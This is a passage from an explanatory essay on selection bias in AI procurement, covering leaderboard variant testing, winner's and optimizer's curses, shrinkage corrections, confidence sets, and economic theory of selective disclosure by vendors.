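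The current rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated April 30, 2026, also address the Llama 4 problem for models that appear on Arena shortly before general release. The provider must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model from the ranking if it turns out to differ.

Companies may still test many private variants, see the results privately and withdraw a variant before its test is complete. Singh and colleagues had asked for a ban on withdrawing scores and for disclosure of how many variants each provider had tried, but the rules include neither. Once the "preliminary" tag is gone, a buyer can be fairly confident that a high Arena score isn't mostly luck, but still has to ask the vendor how many variants it tested. The site can list a model after as few as 1,000 votes, when the standard error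 is about 11 points and the best of 20 identical variants would gain about 20 points by chance.

### Correcting a selected result

The same selection happens on a smaller scale whenever a vendor tunes a system. An engineer writes 100 versions of the instructions given to a model (the prompt), tests them all on the same set of items, and reports the best score. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (2026), an August preprint, measures the effect on three text-sorting tasks, such as telling subjective from objective sentences, with two small models. The researchers varied the number of prompts from 1 to 100 and the number of items from 20 to 200. The best prompt's score was too high by up to 8.8 percentage points, with 100 prompts and 100 items. The excess shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of items, as the standard error does.

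The prompts were also highly correlated, so pools of 105 to 111 behaved like only about 1.5 to 3.5 independent prompts. Prompts written by a language model were the least varied. A hundred of them were equivalent to only 2 to 4 independent prompts, compared with 14 to 24 for handwritten or reworded ones. The preprint says this correlation makes the bias worse, but its figures suggest the opposite, because choosing the best of about three independent prompts leaves less room for luck than choosing the best of 100.

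The comparison of six ways to report the winner supports this. A correction that counted every prompt as independent overshot so badly that it was worse than no correction. The same correction based on the effective number of prompts did as well as or better than the other five on mean squared error, which penalizes large mistakes most. A buyer who learns that a vendor tried 100 prompts should therefore not subtract the full 2.5 standard errors that the formula gives for N = 100. The tasks were easy and the models small, though, so the effective number may be quite different for a large agent.

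Estimating an effective number requires the results of every prompt on every item, which a vendor has and a buyer usually doesn't. A vendor who wants to report an honest figure can avoid the estimate by choosing prompts on some items and scoring them on others. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) developed a version of this, called SIREN, in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*. SIREN starts after tuning, with a fixed shortlist of prompts and a separate pool of test items. It splits the pool in half at random, uses one half to weight the prompts, and scores the weighted mix on the other half. It does this ten times and averages the results.

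They tested SIREN with 11 open models on mathematics and law questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, using two automatic tuning methods and four tuning budgets. The winner's own score was too high by 1.0 to 3.1 points on average, depending on the subject and the tuning method. SIREN's average error was at most 0.2 points.

That comparison favours SIREN, because the researchers measured every method against a reference built on SIREN's own weighting rule. The rule also weights prompts almost equally. A prompt that gets 40% right receives only about 1.1 times the weight of one that gets 30% right, so the reference is close to an average over the shortlist. The winner's excess of 1.0 to 3.1 points therefore includes some real superiority over the average prompt, the same confusion the Arena's organisers complained about. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that differences between reporting rules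 account for part of the gaps.

Their results also include a simpler method, which picks the single best prompt on one half of the items, scores it on the other half, and repeats this with new splits. The resulting scores are 0.7 to 0.9 points below the winning prompt's own score, and this gap is a better guide to how much of that score was luck. The correction is small, but it matters when a vendor advertises a one-point lead.

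All of these methods depend on the vendor to apply them. In *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking*, Komiyama and Maehara (2018) looked at what an outsider can do if the vendor won't. They considered a researcher who tests a new method on N datasets and reports only the favourable results. By convention, a result is significant if a method with no real advantage would do that well at most 5% of the time. The probability of finding at least one significant result for a worthless method is then 1 − 0.95^N, the formula for at least one success in N attempts with a 5% success rate, which gives 64% for 20 datasets.

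Requiring the report to include more datasets doesn't solve this. Komiyama and Maehara prove that if enough datasets exist, a researcher who can leave out a little over half of them can still make a worthless method look significantly better. They also show the effect with two standard classification methods on 66 public datasets. Gradient-boosted trees beat logistic regression on average, but logistic regression looked clearly better on the five datasets that most favoured it, a result that chance alone would produce about 3 times in 1,000.

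One possible defence is a stricter significance test that assumes the researcher picked the best of N datasets. But the reader must know N, and the test is so strict that it rejects many real but modest improvements. Komiyama and Maehara prefer an inspector who draws a few datasets at random and compares the results with the published ones. In their example, an inspector with only five random datasets detected the selection in 959 of 1,000 trials without knowing N.

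The selection in that example was extreme, and a check of five cases would often miss milder selection. The inspector also drew from the same 66 datasets as the researcher, while a buyer running the same check will draw from their own work. If the system does worse there than in the demonstration, the buyer can't tell whether the vendor picked its best results or the buyer's work is harder. The reason makes little difference to the decision to buy, because the buyer's own sample estimates the success rate they will get.

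## Discounting the winner among several vendors

A buyer who compares several vendors is selecting too. Even if every vendor reports all its attempts, the one that ranks first has probably had some luck or promised too much. Oil companies faced this problem more than fifty years ago, when they bid against one another for drilling rights.

### The oil leases

In a common-value auction, the item is worth the same to every bidder, but nobody knows how much. A tract of seabed, for example, holds the same oil whoever drills it, but each company has only its own experts' estimate of the tract's value. Suppose a tract is worth $100 million, and the estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of $20 million. If six companies bid, the highest estimate will average about $125 million, because the expected maximum of six draws from a bell curve is 1.27 standard deviations above the mean.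 The company with that estimate will probably bid the most. The winner therefore tends to be the bidder that overestimated most, an effect called the winner's curse.

Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield (Arco), described the problem in 1971. According to AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*, Arco had won everything it bid on at one sale, which strained its budget for a couple of years, and it wanted to avoid a repeat. A few years later, *On Competitive Bidding* derived the engineers' result from a much more general model.

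In *The Winner's Curse*, Richard Thaler (1988) recounts evidence from auctions of oil leases. Excluding the years before 1950, when land was cheap, the industry had earned less in the Gulf of Mexico than it would have at the local credit union. At a 1969 sale in Alaska, the winning bids totaled $900 million, while the second-highest bids totaled only $370 million. On 77% of the tracts, the winner bid at least twice as much as the runner-up. Thaler points out that such gaps fit the theory but don't prove that anyone was irrational. He also distinguishes two forms of the curse: the winner may lose money, or it may make a smaller profit than it expected.

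Later studies disagree about whether the companies lost money. Mead, Moseidjord and Sorensen examined 1,223 Gulf leases issued between 1954 and 1969 and found that 62% were dry and that the average loss per lease was about $192,000 at a 12.5% discount rate. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau studied the same sales with a 5% real discount rate and found a profit. But they also calculated what each of 18 frequent bidders would have earned by scaling all its bids up or down while its rivals' bids stayed the same. Twelve would have earned more by bidding less. The median firm would have earned the most by bidding 68% of what it did, and Texaco by bidding 15%. The leases are therefore good evidence that many companies bid too much, but weaker evidence that the industry lost money.

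### Why more bidders call for a bigger discount

Bidders can protect themselves by bid shading, which means bidding less than their estimate because a winning estimate is probably too high. If all six companies in the example take the same amount off their estimates, each needs to take off about $25 million for the winner to break even on average. With three bidders the figure is $17 million, and with 20 it is $37 million. The individual estimates are no worse with 20 bidders, but the highest of 20 is usually further from the truth than the highest of three. Capen, Clapp and Campbell wrote that a company that beats two or three others may feel fine, but one that beats 50 should feel "ill".

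More rivals also give a company a reason to bid higher, because a low bid will rarely win, and people tend to act on that reason alone. Thaler describes experiments by Kagel and Levin in which groups of three to five bidders made about 65% of the profit ideal bidders would have made. Groups of six or seven lost 88 cents per auction, while ideal bidders would have made $4.68.

Some oil companies did better than the students. *Uncertainty, Experience and the "Winner's Curse" in OCS Lease Bidding* found that when a tract's value was very uncertain, individual firms bid less if more firms were bidding. The pattern did not appear in a sale where firms had already bid on and owned closely related tracts. That makes sense, because firms with good estimates have little to correct for.

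### Two places where the error can enter an AI purchase

Suppose a buyer runs a pilot with six AI vendors and chooses the one with the highest score. That vendor tends to perform worse than its score, even when every score is an unbiased estimate. This effect is called the optimizer's curse. It comes from errors in the buyer's own measurements, so it can happen even if no vendor promised anything. The hospital that bought the best-looking of six systems was in this position. People often call the effect the winner's curse as well, because the mathematics of the two is so similar.

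If the buyer skips the pilot and chooses the vendor that promises the most for the money, the errors are in the vendors' forecasts of what they can deliver. This is closer to the oil auction, with the vendors as the bidders.

A longer pilot helps with measurement errors but not with a vendor that has already signed a contract it can't fulfil, so the buyer needs to know which problem it faces.

### When vendors compete in promises

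Suppose an insurer asks ten vendors what share of its customer requests their AI agents could resolve without human help. Each agent would in fact resolve 60%, but the vendors haven't seen the requests, and their forecasts are typically off by 10 percentage points. The highest of the ten forecasts will average about 75%. If the insurer signs with that vendor, it should expect the agent to fall about 15 points short of the forecast, even though every vendor answered honestly.

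Accurate bidders are at a disadvantage in such a contest. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, calculates that a bidder with a perfect estimate would beat nine others only if all nine estimated too low, which happens about once in 500 contests. This assumes that the prize is worth the same to everyone and that everyone bids their full estimate. Real vendors also differ in skill, so the highest promise may come from the best product.

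The best evidence on vendors' promises comes from ordinary software projects, where vendors compete on price and the most optimistic one bids lowest. Jørgensen's *How to Avoid Selecting Providers with Bids Based on Over-Optimistic Cost Estimates* describes a field study in which researchers invited 35 companies to bid for the same fixed-price project and hired four. They chose one mainly for price, one mainly for competence, and two for both. The three companies chosen at least partly for price overran their costs by 130% to 174%, while the one chosen mainly for competence overran by 15%.

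Those percentages measure optimism, not value for money. The competent company charged more than seven times as much as the cheapest, so the cheapest would still have been far less expensive after a 174% overrun. But the cheapest company delivered worse software, and the researchers had to spend more effort supporting and monitoring the lower bidders. Four companies on one project are too few to show how large the effect usually is.

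In *A Strong Focus on Low Price When Selecting Software Providers* (2013), Jørgensen analysed 111,487 of the 785,326 small projects on a marketplace, leaving out those that cost under $100 or had only one bidder. Among providers of the same skill, choosing a bid 25% below the average was associated with 9% more failures, or about 22 failures per 100 projects instead of 20, for example. The effect is modest, and clients who chase low prices may differ in other ways too.

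Jørgensen also gives a formula for the overrun to expect from the selected bidder when the bidders' estimates are right on average:

expected overrun = (1 − *r* × *s*₁/*s*₂)(1 − *w*).

Here *r* is the correlation between estimated and actual effort, *s*₁ is the standard deviation of actual effort, *s*₂ is the standard deviation of the estimates, and *w* is the selected bidder's estimate divided by the average estimate. Suppose the average estimate is 1,000 hours and the winner's is 500, so *w* is 0.5. If *r* is 0.6 and *s*₂ is twice *s*₁, the formula gives an overrun of 0.7 × 0.5, or 35% of the average estimate. The work should therefore take about 850 hours, which is 70% more than the winner's estimate.

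A fixed price doesn't fully protect the buyer. Software contracts rarely specify everything, so a vendor that is losing money can cut quality where the contract is vague. The winner's curse can then become what Jørgensen calls "the client's curse". For example, if the contract counts closed requests, the insurer's vendor might have its agent close difficult requests without resolving them. Paying for results can help if the contract defines a result carefully.

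Jørgensen advises buyers to pick two or three providers from a larger pool on competence alone, and to ask only those for bids. A buyer should also compare each bid with an independent estimate or the average bid, and reject one that is far lower unless the provider can explain why. The same check works for AI promises. If nine vendors forecast between 50% and 65% and a tenth forecasts 80%, the tenth should be able to point to something the others lack.

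### The optimizer's curse in numbers

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied the buyer who picks the highest estimate. In their simplest case, three options have equal true values, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate will be too high by 0.85 on average, which Smith and Winkler call the expected disappointment. If each estimate came from a pilot with a standard error of 4 points, the expected disappointment would be 3.4 points. With 30 equal options, it would be about two standard errors.

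The disappointment shrinks when the options differ in true value, because luck then has less influence on which one wins. But it shrinks more slowly than the 2006 paper reported. Smith and Winkler found an error in their simulation and published a correction in 2007. In the table, separation is the gap in true value between each option and the next best, measured in standard errors.

| Separation | Expected disappointment printed in 2006 | Corrected expected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
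|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 42% |
| 0.6 | 0.39 | 0.71 | 59% |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 1.4 | 0.12 | 0.39 | 83% |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

If three vendors have true success rates of 76%, 80% and 84%, and the pilot has a standard error of about 4 points, adjacent vendors are about one standard error apart (a separation of 1.0). The buyer will choose the best vendor 73% of the time, but should still expect the winner to perform about 2.2 points below its pilot score (0.54 × 4). Using the printed figure would have given a discount of only 0.9 points.

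So a buyer can make the right choice and still be disappointed. The statistician Andrew Gelman explains in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the problem is an overestimate of what the optimizer's decisions will bring, not the decisions themselves. A buyer who bases a budget on the winning score will overspend, even after choosing the best vendor.

On large public rankings, the excess is often small in points but large compared with the gaps between systems. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) examined a February snapshot of SWE-bench Verified, in which 173 systems had attempted 500 programming tasks. Two systems tied for first place with 79.2%. To estimate how much of that score was luck, the researchers ranked the systems again 5,000 times, each time on about 270 tasks drawn at random with repeats allowed. For each ranking, they compared the winner's score on the drawn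 tasks with its score on all 500. They then scaled the average excess down to suit the full test.

The leaders' scores came out 0.9 points too high, an error larger than seven of the 13 rises in the record during 2025. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. The two benchmarks with only 50 tasks each needed corrections of more than 3 points, and a buyer's own pilot may well be that short.

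Xu and colleagues checked the method by ranking systems on half the tasks and scoring them on the other half. The winner's average error fell from 2.38 points to 0.73. The method needs every system's result on every task. A buyer who has run its own pilot will have these results.

### Shrinkage

Smith and Winkler recommend a shrinkage correction that they call "disciplined skepticism". It pulls each estimate towards the average of comparable cases, and pulls noisier estimates further.

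Let *V* be a vendor's measured score and σ its standard error. Let *m* be the average true score of comparable systems and τ the standard deviation of their true scores, so τ describes how much such systems really differ. The adjusted score starts at *m* and moves some fraction *w* of the way towards *V*:

adjusted score = *m* + *w*(*V* − *m*).

If *w* is too large, the adjusted score contains too much luck. If it is too small, the buyer throws away real differences between vendors. The average squared error of the adjusted score is

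(1 − *w*)²τ² + *w*²σ²,

where the first part comes from ignoring real differences and the second from chance. Setting the derivative with respect to *w* to zero gives (1 − *w*)τ² = *w*σ², so the best fraction is *w* = τ²/(τ² + σ²). The full formula is therefore

adjusted score = *m* + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)](*V* − *m*).

If both true scores and errors follow bell curves, this is also exactly what Bayes' rule gives as the expected true score.

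Suppose comparable systems average 60 on the buyer's kind of work, with a standard deviation of 8. Vendor A scores 85 with a standard error of 12, and vendor B scores 80 with a standard error of 4. Pilots of roughly nine pass-or-fail tasks for A and 100 for B would give those standard errors. A keeps 64/(64 + 144), or 0.31, of its 25-point lead over the average, so its adjusted score is 67.7. B keeps 64/(64 + 16), or 0.8, of its 20-point lead, so its adjusted score is 76. B is now ahead by more than 8 points, and on these assumptions A has about a 14% chance of being the better system.

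The order can change only because the standard errors differ. If both vendors had taken the same test with the same standard error, shrinkage would have pulled both scores towards 60 by the same proportion and A would have stayed ahead. The correction would still have been worth making, because the buyer needs a realistic estimate of how well the system will perform.

A commenter's example on the online essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* shows how choosing the highest estimate without correcting it can go wrong. One box of coins is accurately labeled 50. Nine others have labels that may be off by up to 19 coins either way, and the highest of these labels is 60. A naive chooser takes the box labeled 60 and gets 45 coins instead of 50, because each of the nine boxes holds 45.

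#### Should the buyer invite more vendors?

A buyer can use the same assumptions to estimate the gain from a longer list of vendors. If every vendor's score has the same standard error, the measured scores have a standard deviation of √(τ² + σ²). On average, the highest of N scores will therefore exceed *m* by that standard deviation times the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. Shrinkage then divides this lead into a real part and a part due to luck. The table keeps τ at 8.

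| Vendors | Standard error | Winner's real lead over the average system | Expected disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 6.1 points | 1.5 points |
| 6 | 4 | 9.1 points | 2.3 points |
| 20 | 4 | 13.4 points | 3.3 points |
| 3 | 12 | 3.8 points | 8.5 points |
| 6 | 12 | 5.6 points | 12.7 points |
| 20 | 12 | 8.3 points | 18.6 points |

A buyer who tests more vendors should expect to choose a better one, but also to find that its test score overstates its real performance by more. Testing three vendors with a standard error of 4 points brings a larger real gain than testing six with a standard error of 12, so a buyer who can afford only a fixed number of test tasks should often use them on fewer vendors.

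This differs from the advice for a buyer who relies on promises, because each extra bidder there adds another chance that someone is wildly optimistic, and the buyer has no measurements to correct for it.

### What shrinkage can't correct

The adjusted scores depend on *m* and τ, which the buyer has to choose. Several readers of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* raised this fair objection. In the example, B stays ahead as long as τ is below about 22. With a larger τ, the buyer believes that systems differ enormously and so barely discounts A's 85. A also moves back in front if τ is 8 but the average system scores above about 77. A buyer should try several plausible values and treat the order as unsettled if it keeps changing.

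The best source for *m* and τ is a set of earlier tests on similar work, by the buyer or by other customers. If the measured scores in that set have a standard deviation of 10 points and each has a standard error of 6, then τ is √(100 − 36), or 8. Scores that vendors publish about themselves are a poor source, because vendors select which scores to publish, and this would make *m* too high.

Old test results are also a poor basis for comparison when AI is improving quickly. March scores on ARC-AGI-3 were under 1%, and anyone who had shrunk a November score towards them would have dismissed a real advance as luck. The comparable systems should therefore be recent.

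Shrinkage can help even when the values are imperfect. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd and colleagues (2026) tested one version in simulations and in real evaluations at Meta. This version reduced bias more than existing methods did, even when the data departed substantially from its assumptions.

Curation is a more serious problem, because shrinkage corrects only for chance errors of a known size. Suppose two vendors have equally good systems and test them on 100 tasks. One tests a single version and reports its score of 80%, while the other tests 20 versions and reports only the best score, 87.5%. Each score has a nominal standard error of about 4 points. With *m* at 60 and τ at 8, shrinkage reduces the scores to 76 and 82, so the second vendor still ranks first. Singh and colleagues found that companies on Chatbot Arena differed in this way in how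 many versions they tested before reporting a score.

No standard discount can fix this, because outsiders can't see how many versions each vendor tried or how alike they were. Yang and Chen (2026) show how much similarity matters in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* In their illustrations, a vendor that privately tests 27 related variants can gain as much from luck as one that tests between 5 and 19 independent ones, depending on how similar the 27 are.

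They therefore calculate instead how many hidden variants a developer could have tried before a claim lost its statistical support. The answer for each claim is a curve, because it depends on the assumed similarity between variants. The claim for one third-place model on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of freely available models, loses its support if the developer tried even three variants. Another model leads its rival by three standard errors, and that claim remains supported under every adjustment they show. A buyer can apply the idea without the mathematics by asking whether a vendor's lead would still look convincing if the vendor had tried ten versions, or fifty.

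Yang and Chen examined 394 claims that a model on that leaderboard was better than the one ranked just below it. Even before they allowed for hidden variants, 391 of those claims lacked statistical support.

### Which vendors could still be the best?

When scores are that close, naming a single winner gives the buyer a false sense of precision. *The Leaderboard Lottery* (2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, examines how often the top-ranked model is truly the best. The researchers repeatedly drew new sets of prompts, using simulated data calibrated to the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. The reported winner was truly the best between 0% and 58% of the time, depending on the task.

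Those figures are less bad for a buyer than they sound. When many models are nearly equal in quality, the top-ranked one will often actually be second or third best, but it will be almost as good as the best. The figures are still a good reason not to pay much extra for the top-ranked model.

The paper proposes replacing the single winner with a confidence set, a list of every model that could plausibly be the best. The set is built to include the true best model at least 95% of the time. The method, called multiple comparisons with the best, compares models on the same prompts and adjusts for the number of comparisons. On the six tasks the researchers simulated, the sets contained between 8 and 35 models.

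A buyer can build a rough confidence set from a pilot. Suppose vendors A, B and C attempt the same 100 tasks and complete 84, 81 and 70. A succeeds on 12 tasks where B fails, and B succeeds on 9 where A fails. The standard error of the difference between two vendors is roughly the square root of the number of tasks on which they disagree, divided by the total number of tasks. A and B disagree on 21 tasks, so the standard error is √21/100, or 4.6 percentage points, and A's 3-point lead could easily be due to chance. A and C disagree on 26 tasks, which gives a standard error of about 5 points, and A's 14-point lead is nearly three times that. With three vendors, the buyer can rule out any vendor that trails the leader by more than about 1.9 standard errors. That excludes C, so the confidence set is A and B, and the buyer can choose between them on price, security or support.

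Xu and colleagues reached a similar result on SWE-bench Verified with a different method, grouping systems whose plausible ranks overlap. Their top group contained 13 of the 173 systems, or 29 under a stricter standard of proof.

Even a ranking based on a huge amount of data can also be fragile. Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, found that removing 0.003% of the votes on Chatbot Arena, or three in every 100,000, could change which model came first. They searched for the most influential votes, so chance would rarely have the same effect, but the result shows how little separated the top two models.

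Even a vendor with a secure first place may not be the best at the tasks a buyer needs done. Neuhof and Benjamini, in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, found that models' ranks varied substantially between subjects within MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. A law firm should therefore build its confidence set from legal tasks.

### Why people discount too little

People make the underlying mistake even in simple settings. Thaler describes 48 auctions in which Bazerman and Samuelson sold jars of coins and similar objects to business students. Each jar was worth $8. The students' average guess was only $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01.

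Eyster and Rabin (2005) offer an explanation in *Cursed Equilibrium*. In their model, people correctly predict how often others will take each action, but underestimate how much those actions depend on what the others know. The parameter χ (chi) measures this mistake, from 0 for a fully rational person to 1 for someone who ignores the connection completely.

Their example is a used car on sale for $1,000. Half of such cars are lemons, worth nothing to anyone, and half are good cars, worth $3,000 to the buyer and $2,000 to the seller. The seller knows which kind this one is and will sell it for $1,000 only if it is a lemon, so a rational buyer refuses. A fully cursed buyer thinks sellers of both kinds are equally willing to sell, values the car at $1,500, and buys it. In general, a buyer with cursedness χ thinks the chance of a good car is χ/2, values the car at $1,500 × χ, and so buys the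 lemon if χ is above two-thirds.

An AI vendor that knows where its system fails is in the seller's position. If it readily guarantees performance on typed invoices but won't discuss handwritten ones, its choice of what to guarantee is evidence of where the system fails. The insurer with ten forecasts should reason the same way, rather than look only at the 75% as a cursed buyer would. The nine lower forecasts are evidence about the tenth vendor's product, because all ten vendors were forecasting results on the same requests with broadly similar technology.

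Eyster and Rabin compared their model with a range of experiments. With one exception, any χ between 0 and 0.6 fitted the results better than full rationality did. The model also explains why bidders in laboratory experiments tend to lose money only in larger auctions. Under a symmetry assumption, it predicts that cursed bidders lose money on average only if there are at least four of them, and a survey of experiments found losses only with five or more. The model doesn't explain why some people bid more than the item could possibly have been worth.

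The model applies better to competing promises than to the optimizer's curse. When a buyer picks the vendor with the highest score in the buyer's own pilot, there is no one else's knowledge to overlook. But the buyer makes a similar mistake by judging the winning score as if that vendor had been picked at random.

Experience does not help much. In another experiment that Thaler describes, students bid for a company whose owner knew its value and would accept any offer at or above it. The value was equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100 a share, and the company was worth 50% more to the bidder. If the owner accepts an offer of $60, the company is worth between $0 and $60 to the owner, or $30 on average, and therefore only $45 on average to the bidder. Every positive offer loses money on average for the same reason. Of 69 business students who played 20 rounds with real money and feedback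 after each one, only five learned to bid a dollar or less.

Construction managers, who regularly bid for contracts, did no better than students in a laboratory auction. The researchers concluded that the managers had learned rules of thumb that worked in their own trade but didn't carry over. An experienced purchasing department may have the same difficulty when buying its first AI system. It can avoid relying on instinct by agreeing on *m*, τ and the cut-off for its confidence set before any vendor presents and anyone has a favourite.

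## Reading what the vendor leaves out

If a buyer asks four vendors for their success rate on the same kind of work, perhaps two will answer. Economists say the buyer should assume the worst about the other two. That is a good starting point, but it holds only under conditions that AI vendors and their customers often don't meet.

### Why silence can mean the worst

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom set out the argument, which economists call unraveling, in separate papers in 1981. Suppose four vendors' systems have success rates of 95%, 60%, 50% and 43% on the buyer's work. Each vendor knows its own rate and can prove it at no cost. The buyer knows the four rates but not which vendor has which, and will pay more for a system it expects to succeed more often.

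If all four vendors stay silent, the buyer can only assume that each has the average rate, 62%. The 95% vendor does better by publishing its result, so it publishes. The buyer now knows that the other three average 51%. The 60% vendor benefited when the buyer assumed 62% but loses when the buyer assumes 51%, so it publishes too. The last two average 46.5%, so the 50% vendor also publishes. Only the 43% vendor is still silent, and the buyer can work out its rate from that.

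The argument assumes that vendors can withhold results but not invent them, so it depends on some way of catching false results, such as a warranty or a spot check.

### What lets a weak vendor hide

A vendor may be silent because it has no result. Dye analysed this possibility in 1985, and accounting research still builds on that work, including *Strategic Withholding and Imprecision in Asset Measurement* by Bertomeu, Cheynel and Cianciaruso. Suppose each of the four vendors has only a 50% chance of having run the test, and the buyer can't tell whether a silent vendor has run it. The 95% and 60% vendors still publish if they have results. But a silent vendor might now be a good one that never ran the test, so the buyer's best estimate for any silent vendor is about 57%. The 50% and 43% vendors therefore do better by withholding their results.

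Publishing may also be expensive, because the vendor has to pay for tests and lawyers and may help its competitors. Suppose publishing costs each vendor as much as it would earn from 10 more points of success rate. The 95% vendor still publishes. The 60% vendor doesn't, because publishing would leave it with the equivalent of 50%, while buyers would assume 51% if it said nothing. Unraveling therefore stops after one step.

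Finally, buyers may not draw the inference. If they keep assuming 62% for every silent vendor, only the 95% vendor has a reason to publish, and buyers overestimate the other three by 11 points on average.

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports laboratory experiments with a simple game in which a sender with private information could disclose it or stay silent, and a receiver then had to act. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence, at least when they did not get repeated feedback. How much senders withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and their expectations were correct on average. A buyer who purchases one AI system every few years also gets little feedback, and so may make the same mistake.

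*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 414 students played a similar game. An urn was equally likely to be red or yellow and contained balls graded A to D. Grade A balls made up 45% of the red urn and 10% of the yellow one. The red urn is like a good product, and the balls are like test results. The sender saw the urn's colour and some balls drawn from it, and could show the receiver a limited number of those balls but could not alter them. The receiver then estimated the chance that the urn was red, and the sender earned more for a higher estimate.

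Senders with only one ball showed it 66% of the time, while the theory predicts at least 78%. Receivers' estimates were too high in every version of the game.

Interpreting an omission is even harder when a vendor answers one question and skips another. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* reports a further experiment, in which senders disclosed more unfavourable information when they could disclose two attributes instead of one. Senders expected receivers to be especially suspicious if only one of the two was missing, but receivers were no more suspicious than when there was only one attribute to disclose. Asking vendors for several results at once may therefore lead them to disclose more bad news, but only while they overestimate how suspicious customers will be.

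### When the vendor fills in every box

A vendor with 50 test results can fill the available space with its best ones, so it has no need to leave a blank. In other versions of the urn game, senders had 10 or 50 balls, could show only one or three, and used 95% to 100% of the available space. With A worth 4 and D worth 1, a ball drawn at random is worth 2.5 on average. When senders could show one ball, the average value was 2.31 if they had only one ball, counting a withheld ball as a D, and 3.63 if they had ten.

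Farina and colleagues point out that requiring senders to fill every space does little here, since they already fill nearly all of them. But receivers, who knew how many balls the sender had, trusted the same evidence less when that number was higher. They didn't discount it enough, but even a partial discount is a good reason to ask vendors how many attempts they made.

#### How much choice should the vendor have?

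In *The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure*, Fishman and Hagerty (1990) studied someone who can prove some but not all of what they know. They showed that rules limiting this person's choice of what to disclose make the disclosure more informative in some circumstances.

An example with pass-or-fail tests shows why the circumstances matter. Half the products are good and half are poor, and the buyer accepts a product only if its vendor shows a pass. The last three columns give the share of products the buyer judges correctly.

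| Tests | Good product passes | Poor product passes | Buyer names one test | Vendor picks from 2 tests | Vendor picks from 20 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 50% | 70% | 62% | 50% |
| Hard | 50% | 10% | 70% | 78% | 56% |

When the tests are easy, letting the vendor choose which result to show helps poor products most, because good ones would usually have passed anyway. On hard tests, a good product fails a single test chosen in advance half the time, so a second chance lets many more good products pass but few poor ones. If the vendor can show the best of 20 attempts, the buyer does little better than by tossing a coin.

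The theory behind the urn game predicts the same rise and fall. When the sender shows three balls, the predicted correlation between the urn's colour and the receiver's estimate is 0.70 if the sender has only those three, 0.85 if the sender picks the best three of ten, and 0.24 if the sender picks the best three of 50. The information in the students' choices changed in the predicted directions, though some differences were too small to rule out chance.

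#### When a selected score is more informative than a random one

*Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2018) works out when a buyer learns more from the best of several scores than from one score chosen at random. Suppose a good system's true score is two standard errors above a poor system's, and chance errors follow the bell curve. The buyer sets a pass mark that a poor system reaches 5% of the time. If each vendor reports one random score, the buyer rejects 36% of the good systems. If the buyer knows that each vendor is reporting the best of ten independent scores, it can raise the pass mark to keep the poor systems' pass rate at 5%, and it then rejects only about 3.5% of the good systems.

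This works because the highest of ten scores varies less than a single score, with a standard deviation of 0.59 standard errors. Selection also raises good and poor systems' scores by the same amount on average, so it doesn't narrow the gap between them.

When a vendor reports only its best score, the effect of more attempts on how informative that score is depends on how luck is distributed. Each score is the true value plus an error ε, and *F*(ε) is the chance that the error is no larger than ε. More attempts always make the best score more informative if log(−log *F*(ε)) is a concave function of ε, and always make it less informative if the function is convex. The bell curve meets the first condition. An exponential distribution meets the second, and because very lucky results are more common under it, the best score depends more on extreme luck. The Gumbel distribution is in between.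 Selecting the best score then only adds a constant, so the buyer neither gains nor loses.

The buyer must also know how many attempts the vendor made. If the vendor secretly reports the best of ten and the buyer keeps the original pass mark, a poor system passes 40% of the time instead of 5%. Di Tillio and colleagues found that uncertainty about the number of attempts also tends to hurt the buyer, though the selected score can still be better than a random one. The buyer can't rely on this benefit, because AI vendors rarely publish the number and their attempts are often too alike to count as independent. The benefit is also only relative to seeing one random score. If the vendor has ten scores, the buyer should ask for all of them, since their average has only 0.32 times the standard error of a single score.

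#### Choosing where to run the trial

A vendor can also choose a favourable place for a trial and then report everything that happened there. *Persuasion Bias in Science* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017) cites Allcott's analysis of 111 trials of an energy-saving programme, covering more than eight million Americans. The early trials tended to take place where the programme worked best, and its effect declined at later sites.

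In their model, a treatment either works or doesn't at each of two sites. The researcher secretly learns whether it works at one of them, then runs the trial there if it does and at the other site if it doesn't. In the simplest case, where everything has a 50% chance, an evaluator who sees the best possible trial result would normally expect the treatment to work at 75% of sites, but only 67% if they know how the researcher picks sites.

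An evaluator who needs 70% will then never approve the treatment, however well the trial goes. Both sides would be better off if the researcher could not choose. A vendor with a good product therefore has a selfish reason to let a demanding customer pick the department for a pilot.

### What vendors told US local governments

The best evidence on what AI vendors leave out comes from the GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 US public bodies. It asks vendors to complete an AI FactSheet with 23 open-ended questions on topics like training data, performance and intended use. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined 39 completed forms and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies.

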